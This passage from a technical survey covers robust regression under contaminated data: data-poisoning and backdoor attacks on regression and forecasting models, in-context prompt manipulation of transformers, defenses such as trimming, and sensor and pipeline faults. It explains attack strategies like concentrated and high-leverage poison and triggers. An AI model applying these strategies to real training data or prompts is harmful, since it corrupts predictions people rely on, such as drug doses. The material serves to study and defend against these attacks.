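Methods that average nearby rows are also vulnerable. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) notes that a single infinite target makes a kernel average infinite. Truncating the targets prevents this, but leaves a squared bias that grows at least as fast as ε².

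An attacker can do more damage by concentrating the bad rows in one region. With 100 bad rows out of 10,000, ε is 1%. If all 100 fall in a neighborhood of 200 rows, half of the rows in the local average are bad, and the prediction there can move by *R*/2. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023) identifies concentration as the attacker's best strategy. It also finds that if the number of bad rows is small enough, the error shrinks with more data as fast as it would without them.

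### Leverage within the permitted range

A regression line gives unequal weights to the rows, so the limit of ε*R* does not hold for its predictions. For many evenly spaced inputs, the weight of the last row in the prediction at the end of the line is about 4/*n*. An attacker who changes only targets, and picks the fraction ε of rows nearest that end, can move the prediction there by up to

(4ε − 3ε²)*R*.

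At 10% this is 0.37*R*, against 0.1*R* for the mean.

Choosing the inputs as well gives the attacker far more power. Let all inputs and targets lie between 0 and 1, and let the genuine rows lie exactly on the line *y* = *x*, with inputs that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker adds copies of the row (1, 0). Each entry passes the range check, but the combination is far from the line and five standard deviations from the average input. If these rows make up a fraction ε of the file, the fitted slope is

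(0.01 − 0.25ε) / (0.01 + 0.25ε).

With 4% bad rows, the slope is zero, so the prediction no longer depends on the input. The prediction at an input of 1 falls from 1 to 0.48, which is thirteen times the maximum shift of ε*R* for a mean. With 20% bad rows, the slope is −0.67.

### The 2018 attacks and the trimming defense

Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of linear models that predict warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using 1,400 records from each data set. Their strongest attack starts from copies of genuine rows with altered targets, then repeatedly adjusts both inputs and targets in the direction that most increases the retrained model's error, keeping every value between 0 and 1. A faster attack needs little knowledge of the model. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it, this attack samples realistic rows, rounds each input to an end of its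 range, gets the model's prediction and sets the target to the end of its range farther from that prediction.

The strongest attack raised the mean squared error to up to 155.7 times that of the clean model. One model, fitted by LASSO (least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients), predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding in overdose. Poisoning 20% of the training rows changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. Poisoning 8% changed it by at least 75% for half of the patients.

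The TRIM defense repeatedly refits the model to the rows with the smallest residuals, much like least trimmed squares. In nearly every case, its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and in one case on house prices it was 6.4% lower. Huber regression could produce a higher error than using no defense, in one case 3.28 times as high.

They also prove a guarantee for TRIM, and the argument is short. Suppose that *n* rows are genuine, that the attacker adds *p* more, and that plain least squares on the genuine rows has a mean squared error of *L*. TRIM looks for the *n* rows with the lowest total squared error. Keeping exactly the genuine rows is one option, so the best total is at most *nL*. Any choice of *n* rows includes at least *n* − *p* genuine ones, so the mean squared error on those is at most

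*nL* / (*n* − *p*).

If poison makes up 20% of the file, *p* is *n*/4 and the bound is 1.33*L*. Jagielski and colleagues give a factor of 1.25, which corresponds to *p* = *n*/5. The bound excludes up to *p* genuine rows, possibly those with the most informative inputs, and the model's errors on them can be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee also assumes that TRIM finds the best subset, but like least trimmed squares, TRIM can stop at a wrong line. In the example with 20% of rows at (1, 0), TRIM starts from a random 80% of the rows, about a fifth of them bad, and fits a slope of about −0.67. The bad rows then have residuals of size 0.13, while the genuine rows have a typical residual of 0.17, so TRIM keeps every bad row and drops a quarter of the genuine ones. Further rounds settle at a slope of about −0.85, although the correct line fits 80% of the rows perfectly. Restarting from random pairs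 of rows would help here too.

TRIM needs an estimate of *p*. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. Test error increased both when the estimate was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which made TRIM discard useful genuine rows.

### Poisoned rows that look ordinary

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study an attacker who also tries to avoid detection. The attacker maximizes a weighted difference between the model's error and a measure of detection risk. To compute the risk, they shift the clean fit up and down by one noise scale σ and multiply the poison's squared errors from the two shifted fits. For a single row with residual *r* from the clean fit, the product is proportional to

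(*r*² − σ²)².

The risk is zero when the row lies exactly one σ from the clean fit, as far away as a typical genuine row. They describe the formula as penalizing points near the edges of a confidence interval, which is the opposite of what it does.

A calculation shows why robust methods fail on such rows. Suppose the model predicts a single number, 70% of the targets are genuine with normal noise, and the other 30% all lie one σ above the truth. The table gives each method's error in a large sample.

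| Method | Error of the fit, in σ | Increase in squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (least squares) | 0.30 | 9% |
| Huber, cutoff 1.345σ | 0.34 | 12% |
| Median | 0.57 | 32% |
| Trimming 30% of rows | 0.72 | 52% |
| Trimming 40% of rows | 0.84 | 71% |

Every robust method does worse than the mean against this attack. The poisoned targets are close together, so trimming treats them as the center of the data and discards genuine rows on the other side. The mean would do much worse than the robust methods if the attacker used distant values, but a range check or a quick look at the data would catch many of those.

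The experiments are consistent with this calculation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned linear models on four data sets, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units on two of those sets, loan rates and heart disease. They compared no defense with TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for outliers among the gradients. When the attacker prioritized stealth, most defenses produced a larger test error than no defense. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defenses helped only while less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The defenses did worse on the networks than on the linear models, at least for the loan data.

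The design puts the defenses at some disadvantage, because the trimming methods always rejected 40% of the rows, even when the attacker had poisoned only a few. But a defender who does not know the poisoned fraction has to guess, and the table shows that trimming exactly the right share fails too.

Their own defense, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear model, which estimates its own uncertainty, and keeps only rows within half a predictive standard deviation of the prediction. Poison that disagrees with the genuine rows widens this band. In the example above, the band runs from about −0.18σ to 0.78σ, so it excludes the poison, and the remaining rows give an error of 0.28σ. BayesClean did better than most other defenses once more than 20% to 30% of the rows were bad, though defending the networks remained difficult. (As printed, the rule compares absolute values, so it would accept every row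 with a target of 0.)

The attacker in these tests did not know which defense was in use. An attacker who knew BayesClean's rule could place the poison just under 0.63σ above the truth, inside the band, and cause an error of about 0.43σ.

### Triggers in forecasting data

An integrity attack can leave ordinary predictions intact. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a short pattern, called the trigger, at several places in the training data and follows each copy with a chosen outcome. The trained model then predicts that outcome whenever the trigger appears.

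*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why poisoning works on models that forecast many related series, such as traffic sensor readings. A model trained with squared error learns the average outcome that follows each kind of history. When the trigger appears, the forecast therefore shifts by the average change the attacker made to the outcomes that follow the trigger in the training data.

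A robust loss helps little here. The planted events may be only a few percent of the data, but nearly every history that contains the trigger has a false outcome, so the poison among those rows exceeds the 50% ceiling from the first section. Trimming by loss also fails, because a trigger that always precedes the same outcome is easy to learn. Obioma and colleagues report that in the *TimeGuard* (2026) tests, poisoned stretches of data reached the same training loss as clean ones within a few epochs.

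Obioma and colleagues tested four published attacks on six types of neural network and five data sets: three on road traffic, one on weather and one on electricity. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 30% of the series, with events starting at 3% of the time steps. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's outcome than to the true one. The success rate with the trigger exceeded the rate without it by as much as 0.998.

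The attack needs repetition, so their defense, SafeTime, looks for patterns that recur more often than the daily cycle would explain. It then replaces all training targets of the suspicious series with estimates from the other series. This reduced the effect to at most 0.096. Against an attacker who could run the complete defense on each candidate poison, the effect fell from 0.73–0.95 to 0.003–0.015.

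The results are strong, but the method needs a majority of clean series that closely predict the poisoned ones. It also raises false alarms. In one test on the weather data, it flagged nine of the fifteen clean series along with all six poisoned ones.

### Attackers who adapt during training

The breakdown point of a trimmed fit applies when the attacker corrupts the data once, before training starts. In Werner's example from the previous section, an attacker who controls half of the targets instead changes them after every epoch. Each change alters the training objective, so a guarantee for any single data set does not limit the total drift.

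For a model that predicts one number, an attacker needs far less than half of the rows. Suppose that training keeps the half of the rows with the smallest residuals, that 30% of the rows are bad, and that the prediction has already drifted a large distance *D* above the genuine rows. The attacker sets the bad targets 0.9*D* above the prediction. Their residuals are smaller than those of the genuine rows, so training keeps all of them, plus 20% of the rows that are genuine. Refitting moves the prediction up by

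(0.3 × 0.9*D* − 0.2 × *D*) / 0.5 = 0.14*D*.

The distance grows by 14% in every round. In general, the attack works when the bad rows outnumber the genuine rows that training keeps. If training trims half of the data, the attack works when more than a quarter of the rows are bad, although the ordinary breakdown point is one half. Trimming less makes this attack harder but lowers the ordinary breakdown point. When more than a third of the rows are bad, no trimming fraction prevents both this attack and ordinary breakdown.

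A range check stops the drift at the edge of the range, but the damage can still exceed that of plain averaging. If 30% of the rows are bad and lie at the edge, and 20% are genuine and lie at the other end, the prediction settles at 0.6*R. The plain mean would have moved by at most 0.3*R.

Training on a fixed copy of the data prevents this attack, but systems that learn continuously from live data cannot easily use one.

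### Guarantees for individual predictions

Other work tries to prove a limit on how much a given number of bad rows can change a prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median prediction of many models. For example, 10,000 rows could be split into 201 separate groups, with one model trained on each. Each bad row then affects only one model, so 100 bad rows leave at least 101 of the 201 models unaffected, and the median stays within the range of those models' predictions. The drawback is that each model trains on only about 50 rows. Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

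*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead follows a single model through training and calculates a range for each weight that contains its value under every permitted attack. To keep the ranges finite, the method clips every component of each row's gradient to between −κ and κ, so *m* added rows can change any component of the summed gradient by at most *m*κ.

The ranges can be very loose. In a small classification test with 128 rows and one flipped label, the fast version took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a width of 15. The fast version often needs large batches or few epochs to give useful guarantees.

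### Averaging updates from many participants

In distributed training, many computers each calculate an update from their own data, and a server averages the updates. An attacker who controls one of 100 participants can make the average equal any vector *u* by sending 100*u* minus the sum of the other updates. The average has a breakdown point of 1/100 for the same reason as in the first section, and so does any fixed weighted average that gives the attacker's participant a nonzero weight.

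The server often doesn't see the training data, so it can check only the updates. If it limits every component of an update to between −κ and κ, a fraction ε of dishonest participants can bias the average by at most 2εκ. But a small bias can move the model a long way, because training settles where the honest updates cancel the bias. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, that point is up to 2εκ/λ from the correct one. With ε = 1% and κ = 1, the maximum distance is 0.02 for a curvature of 1, but 2 for a curvature of 0.01. The directions that the data constrain least are therefore the easiest to attack, as in linear regression.

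The recent guarantees for clipped training described in the fourth section have a similar form. Distributed training also helps the adaptive attacker, because participants normally receive the current model before sending each update.

### Regression on examples in a prompt

Some language models can perform regression without training on the task. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and targets, followed by a new input, and the model predicts the missing target. An attacker can therefore corrupt the prediction by altering only the prompt.

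*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies this for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier work had shown that a single-layer linear transformer trained on such prompts learns to carry out one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With one input per example and a suitable step size, starting from zero, its prediction at a new input *x* is

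the average of *x*·*x*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ over the examples in the prompt.

This is a mean of products, so one extreme term can shift it by any amount. If the prompt has 20 examples and both the new input and one example's input are 1, adding 200 to that example's target raises the prediction by 10. Changing the example's input can have the same effect, because the input multiplies the target. The paper proves that altering a single example is enough to control the output, and attributes this to the gradient step the network has learned.

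The proof is about a much simpler network than the language models people use, and those models may handle numbers differently. Later work, such as *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025), also covers classification.

### Official guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine learning, including poisoning. It offers common terminology and ways to manage the risks, but it is voluntary guidance and does not require anyone to test training data for poison. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers have no foolproof defense against such attacks.

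## Sensor faults and errors in the data pipeline

Training data can also go wrong without an attacker. An instrument breaks, a program decodes a number wrongly, or an export writes −9999 where a reading is missing. Some of these faults produce the distant outliers studied in breakdown theory. Others stay inside the normal range, and robust methods protect much less against these.

### Faults inside and outside the normal range

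| Fault | Example | Does the value leave the normal range? |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | A damaged signal turns into a reading of 6,500 °C | Usually, and by a lot |
| Missing-value code | −9999 in a column of temperatures | Yes, unless the code is 0 |
| Unit mistake | Watt-hours in a column of kilowatt-hours | Usually, by a fixed factor |
| Saturation | A wind gauge that stops at 50 m/s reports 50 in a stronger wind | No |
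| Stuck reading | A thermometer repeats 21.4 for a week | No |
| Drift | A thermometer gains 0.1 °C a month | Not for a long time |

Spikes often come from software. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a system that stores an out-of-range reading as a binary key and then decodes the key as an extreme value.

Some missing-value codes are easier to detect than others. In *Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026), the software loaded missing satellite readings as numbers of around 10³⁰. Their squares are too large for the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, so training with squared loss would fail immediately. A code of −9999 does not cause this failure, and a code of 0 may look like a real reading. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) found 1,848 minutes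 with a recorded wind speed of exactly zero. In 400 of them, temperature and humidity were also missing and the wind just before and after was generally well above zero, so those zeros were probably missing values. The study kept the other zeros, which came in calm periods.

Unit mistakes can be common. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (Liang, 2026) collects published figures on electricity meters, including a British panel in which 7.2% of expected daily readings were probably in the wrong unit.

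The faults in the last three rows of the table fall outside the theory in different ways. If a sensor sticks at its average value in a random 5% of rows, the least-squares slope shrinks by 5%. A robust loss can reject only the rows where the true value was far from the stuck value.

A wind gauge that saturates at 50 m/s reads too low in every stronger wind. Such rows may be a tiny share of the file, but in the strongest storms all the targets are wrong, so no robust loss can recover the true speed there.

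*Tureis* (2026), a system for handling sensor faults in smart homes, defines drift as a deviation that builds up gradually. If a thermometer's error grows by 0.1 °C a month for two years, its readings end up 2.4 °C too high and are 1.2 °C too high on average. The median error is also 1.2 °C, because nearly every reading is wrong. Robust methods rely on a majority of the rows being correct, and here most are wrong. The measure of departure that Hampel preferred, described in the first section, lets every observation shift a little, so it describes drift better than the gross-error model does.

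### One −9999 among 10,000 targets

In a set of 10,000 temperatures with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, replacing one reading of 20 with −9999 lowers the mean by 10,019/10,000, or about 1. The variance rises to about 25 + 10,019²/10,000, or 10,060, so the standard deviation rises to about 100.

People usually standardize the targets before training a network, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Here this leaves the clean targets with a spread of 0.05 instead of 1, so the gross errors distort the targets before training starts. The mean and standard deviation are the maximum-likelihood estimates for a normal distribution, so standardization is itself a fit with a breakdown point of zero. Gross errors can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large, as the third section described.

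A plain least-squares fit comes out the same in the original units whatever the scaling. But several other parts of training depend on the scale:

- Always predicting the mean gives an average squared loss of 1, of which the bad row contributes 0.9975. Learning to predict every clean target perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.0025, so a rule that stops training when the loss no longer improves by 1% would stop before the network had learned anything.
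- LASSO, the penalized form of least squares from the previous section, moves each slope towards zero by a fixed amount when the inputs are standardized and uncorrelated. If that amount is 0.1, it removes every slope, because the clean data support slopes of at most 0.05.
- Huber's cutoff of 1.345 now corresponds to 135 °C. A second faulty reading of 150 °C would lie within the cutoff and pull on the fit as strongly as under squared loss.
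- On clean test data, a model that always predicts the mean has a standardized squared error of 0.0026, which looks excellent.

Deleting the bad row after standardization leaves the remaining data on the wrong scale. Correcting the scale requires recomputing the mean and standard deviation without that row.

Minimum–maximum scaling, the rescaling to between 0 and 1 from the sixth section, does even worse. It puts the clean temperatures, which run from about 1 to 39, between 0.996 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. More data would help standardization, since one code among a million temperatures raises the standard deviation only to 11.2, but it would not help minimum–maximum scaling, which depends on the two most extreme values at every sample size.

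The robust alternative is to subtract the median and divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Replacing one value moves the median by at most about 0.001 and leaves the scale at 5.

| Scaling | Amount subtracted | Divisor | Spread of the clean targets | Position of the bad value |
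|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 19.0 | 100.3 | 0.05 | −99.9 |
| Minimum and maximum | −9999 | 10,038 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Median and MAD | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1 | −2,004 |

Robust scaling repairs the clean targets but leaves the bad one 2,004 units away. With squared loss, the bad target's first gradient is about 20 times larger than after standardization, so training may become less stable. Robust scaling therefore needs to be combined with a robust loss or a check that removes the row. With Huber's loss at the usual cutoff, the bad value would move a fitted constant by less than 0.001 °C. Scaling by the MAD also fails when more than half the values are identical, as in hourly rainfall, where most hours are dry, because the MAD is then zero and cannot be used as a divisor.

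### Faults in single channels

A record from a machine or a weather station may hold readings from a hundred channels. If 1% of the readings fail independently, about 63% of the records contain an error. Methods that discard or down-weight whole records can withstand errors in at most half of the records, and with 100 channels they reach that limit when only 0.7% of the readings are bad.

*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) surveys cellwise contamination, in which individual readings are bad rather than whole records. If each reading independently has a 5% chance of being bad, 51% of records with 14 channels contain a bad reading, as do 97% of records with 70 channels. Forecasting models are especially exposed because each training example contains a stretch of history. A model that reads 96 past time steps of 21 variables has 2,016 numbers in each input. If each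 number independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, 87% of the inputs contain an error.

Assuming that channels fail independently is pessimistic. If a network failure takes out all 100 channels at the same moments, a 1% rate of bad readings spoils only 1% of records, and discarding those records works well. Real faults fall somewhere between these two cases.

Standard robust estimates of a multivariate center can fail when far fewer than half of the readings are bad. Suppose each record has 100 readings, one per channel, and someone changes one reading in each record so that the record adds up to a million. If the changes rotate through the channels, only 1% of the readings in each channel are bad. But all the records lie on one distant plane, and reflecting the data in that plane changes nothing. An estimate that reflects whenever the data are reflected must therefore lie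 on the plane, so its coordinates average 10,000. Hubert and colleagues give the general limit on the share of bad readings as about 1/*d* for *d* channels. Taking the median of each channel separately avoids this failure because that estimate does not always reflect with the data, but it ignores the relationships between channels.

Those relationships matter for finding faulty values that fall within the normal range. In a data set of 297 cars, a recorded acceleration time of 0 seconds is obviously wrong. But the width recorded for the Fiat 500 Abarth looks ordinary on its own, and only comparison with the car's other features, such as its top speed, shows that it is too small.

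*Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* repairs single readings instead of dropping whole records. It estimates how the inputs vary together, marks the readings that don't fit, and replaces each with the best linear prediction from the rest of its record. It then runs a trimmed regression to deal with wrong targets. The same repair works on new inputs, which matters because a sensor that failed during training can fail again in use. Even a well-fitted ordinary linear model multiplies a faulty input by its coefficient and may predict a value far outside anything in the training data.

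### Measured damage in weather and energy forecasting

The placeholder problem occurs in a public benchmark. Chen and Liu (2026) forecast the carbon dioxide concentration at a German weather station from 2020 measurements in *CATF*. They left 50 placeholder values of −9999 in the training data, which has about 42,000 rows. These values raise the standard deviation of the target from 18.5 to 359 parts per million (ppm), so after standardization the clean targets have a standard deviation of about 0.05, as in the example above.

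They trained each of five neural forecasters alone and inside CATF, a system that sends each input to one of three copies of a forecaster. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts for the next 16 hours, in ppm², averaged over five runs. "Whole file" means one mean and standard deviation for all training data, and "per window" means separate ones for each stretch of 96 past readings.

| Forecaster | Whole file, alone | Whole file, in CATF | Per window, alone | Per window, in CATF |
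|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 204.7 | 194.9 | 447.0 | 178.3 |
| TimesNet | 245.6 | 215.9 | 418.6 | 158.5 |
| Informer | 1,733 | 442.7 | 4,402 | 155.7 |
| FEDformer | 28,741 | 351.3 | 1,208,418 | 181.7 |
| Autoformer | 39,860 | 419.5 | 1,933,907 | 210.1 |

The clean training targets have a variance of about 342, so an error of 28,741 is far worse than predicting a constant. It corresponds to a typical error of 170 ppm in a quantity that usually varies by 18.5 ppm. Chen and Liu attribute the largest errors to the codes.

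Per-window scaling probably made things worse because a code can fall just after the window. If the 96 past readings have a standard deviation of 10 ppm, the code lies about 1,000 standard deviations from their mean, compared with 29 when the whole file shares one scale.

The damage also varied widely between runs. For forecasts of 336 steps with whole-file scaling, Informer's average error over five runs was 77,472, with a standard deviation of 170,210. That is close to the largest standard deviation five runs with this average could have, so one run produced nearly all of the error. A developer who trained the model once could easily have missed the problem.

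The study does not compare these models with the same models trained on a cleaned file, so it does not isolate the effect of the codes. The gains from CATF are also hard to interpret because, according to the listed settings, the CATF versions clipped their gradients at 1 and the standalone forecasters did not. Clipping limits the influence of targets far from the prediction, as shown in the fourth section, so it may account for much of the improvement on this file.

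The codes also affect many more training examples than there are codes. With a 720-step forecast, a single code is part of the target in 720 examples. If the 50 codes are consecutive, they affect about 2% of the examples, but if they are far apart, they could affect most of them.

Liang's experiment on electricity use is better controlled, though it did not include neural networks. It used hourly data from twelve US buildings, with 2016 for training and April to December 2017 for testing. Liang planted six kinds of faults in the training data and left the test data clean. Three were single missing, negative or spiking values, and three were eight-hour blocks of zeros, a constant value, or readings multiplied by 100. The scores are errors relative to a simple seasonal rule that repeats last week's reading, so a model that scores above about 1 is no better than that rule.

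| Training data | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planted faults | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.812 |
| Faults in 0.10% of rows | 1.415 | 1.040 | 1.192 |
| Faults in 1.6% of rows | 4.545 | 3.393 | 2.843 |
| 1.6% faults, after automatic repair | 0.729 | 0.711 | 0.806 |

The error of gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, rose by 86% when 108 of the 105,408 rows were bad. One model served all the buildings, so a fault in one meter also affected the forecasts for other buildings. The average error rose most, from 36 to 251 kilowatt-hours, for the building with two blocks of readings inflated a hundredfold.

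Liang did not measure the damage from each kind of fault separately, but the detection rates fit the distinction made above. At the higher density, the checks found all the unit mistakes, 93% of the spikes and only 68% of the stuck readings.

There is less evidence on neural networks with faulty sensor data. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) trained a transformer to reproduce its own inputs. This is a form of regression, and it flags anomalies by their large residuals. On both data sets where the anomalies in the training data were known, leaving them in made the network worse at detecting new ones. Replacing the squared loss helped on both. These results agree with robust statistics, but two data sets are too few to establish which loss is best.

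### Wrong labels in models of atomic forces

Chemists train neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. The targets come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), and a failed calculation acts like a faulty sensor. According to *ChemReporter* (2026), which presents a program for preparing such data, atoms placed too close together can produce forces above 100 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), about 6,000 times the typical error of the networks tested in the paper.

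The *ChemReporter* study trained two networks, MACE and ViSNet, on about 1.6 million structures, then trained them again after removing about 6,000 suspicious ones, fewer than 0.4%. MACE's average force error, 17.9 meV/Å before the removal, was 17.2 afterward, and ViSNet's dropped by a similar amount, to 16.5 from 17.3. Most energy errors fell too, but MACE's root mean squared energy error rose from 59.7 to 62.0 meV. *Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), which describes a software library for such models, also reports that filtering on forces made force predictions more accurate and energy predictions slightly less so.

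A 4% to 5% gain is real but small. Small errors in the labels do even less harm. *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces* (2025) found that networks trained on unfiltered data could still predict fairly well the forces that more precise calculations gave. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) found that fitted models partly corrected the errors of low-precision calculations. Errors that vary between structures tend to average out over many of them, but a few huge errors, or many errors in the same direction, do not.

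The publicly released model MACE-MPA-0 shows the effect of many errors in the same direction. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to search the model for physical mistakes. For some molecules and atoms attached to metal surfaces, it predicted that pulling the parts apart would release energy. Its energy for an oxygen atom on nickel was 3.09 electronvolts too high for the atom to be stable there, although the predicted structure still had a normal bond.

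The error probably came from the training labels, which mixed two kinds of DFT calculation with different energy references, like a column that mixes two units. This happened because the database behind them applied a correction only to certain metals combined with oxygen or fluorine. The error appeared in 27 of the 40 metal–molecule combinations that the correction covers and in none of the other 72. Another network, SevenNet-Omni, can switch between references, and switching it raised the energies by an average of 4.8 electronvolts inside the affected group and lowered them by 0.02 outside it.

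Each label was correct by its own convention, so a range check would not have caught the problem. A robust loss would probably not have helped either, because the shifted labels were not a scattered minority.

### What screening achieves and what it discards

A range check takes little compute and works well against distant values. Suppose the 10,000 temperatures must lie between −60 and 60 °C. The worst single error that can pass is then 80 °C from the mean, so it moves the mean by 0.008 and raises the standard deviation from 5 to 5.06. As the previous section showed, an attacker can still do considerable damage inside the permitted range. Some accidental faults can too. If part of the file is in Fahrenheit, a temperature of 20 °C appears as 68 and fails the check, but 10 °C appears as 50 and passes. About a fifth of the Fahrenheit readings would pass, all of them from cooler days.

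Some checks use physical laws instead of limits. The forces on an isolated group of atoms must add up to zero, so a nonzero sum means the calculation is faulty, even if each force looks normal. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (2025) found significant nonzero sums in several molecular data sets.

To detect slow drift, *Data Quality Audit and Bivariate Temperature-Humidity Analysis of a Long-Term LoRaWAN Network* (2026) suggests predicting one sensor's readings from those of others and flagging residuals larger than three times the root mean squared error. This can catch drift that stays within physical limits, but it has the same weakness as the three-sigma rule in the third section, because at most one record in nine can exceed the threshold if the root mean squared error is computed from the same records. The model must also be trained on data from before the drift began, or it will learn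 the drift as normal.

The main objection to screening is that it removes genuine extremes. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a collection of US wind measurements, excludes speeds above 50 m/s, and its documentation warns against using it to study hurricanes and tornadoes. The documentation also mentions possible selection bias, because some sensors are less reliable during extreme storms.

Screening also biases the data that remain. Suppose that under certain storm conditions the true wind averages 48 m/s with a standard deviation of 5. Dropping every reading above a limit of 50 m/s leaves an average of 45.2, so a model trained on the screened data would underestimate the wind in these storms by almost 3 m/s. Collecting more data would not remove this error.

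Leaving out extreme data points harms nonlinear models more than linear ones. Servotte, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023), in *Smart initialisation and approximating loss function for robust regression*, point out that nonlinear models extrapolate unreliably, so ignoring part of the data can make them perform very poorly at the edges of the data range. This applies to trimmed losses as much as to screening the data before training.

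Limits also vary between studies. *MolCryst-MLIPs* (2026) removes structures with atomic forces above 10 eV/Å as unphysical, while the *ChemReporter* experiment used a limit of 15 eV/Å. The *ChemReporter* study warns against removing structures merely because a model predicts them poorly, since this makes the model look better than it is. Its test used only screened validation data, so it could not show whether filtering hurt predictions for valid high-energy structures.

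*Orb-v3* (2025) reports that models trained on a large set of DFT calculations behaved oddly on pairs of atoms. Filtering out unusual energies, forces and stresses did not fully solve the problem. The only completely effective remedy was to keep just the data from simulated atomic motion, which meant discarding valid calculations. The developers called this dissatisfying.

Plausible screening rules can remove a lot of good data. Liang's first screening program removed 22,033 rows, of which only 19 contained planted faults. One meter recorded in such coarse steps that its readings often stayed the same for hours, so the check for stuck sensors discarded 97.9% of its training year. The check for long runs of zeros removed the night hours of buildings that were really idle then. The forecasts were 25% worse than with no screening.

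The second version set a separate threshold for stuck readings on each meter, based on that meter's clean history. Where possible, it replaced flagged hours with the median for the same weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks. It produced the repaired results in the table above and kept 95.8% of the training targets. But for one meter the new threshold was 1,371 hours, or 57 days, so an eight-hour fault there would go undetected. Liang designed this version after seeing the first one fail, so its success is somewhat weaker evidence.

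Screening can drop the unreliable values in a record and keep the rest. *Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for the MoS2/Sapphire System* (2026) left the stresses of 2,812 training structures out of the loss because the calculated values were unreliable. For 1,581 of these it also left out the energy, but the network still learned from their forces. *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) removed structures when a preliminary model's error was more than three times its predicted uncertainty. It published the removed structures separately, so other researchers can check whether the calculations or the preliminary model was wrong.
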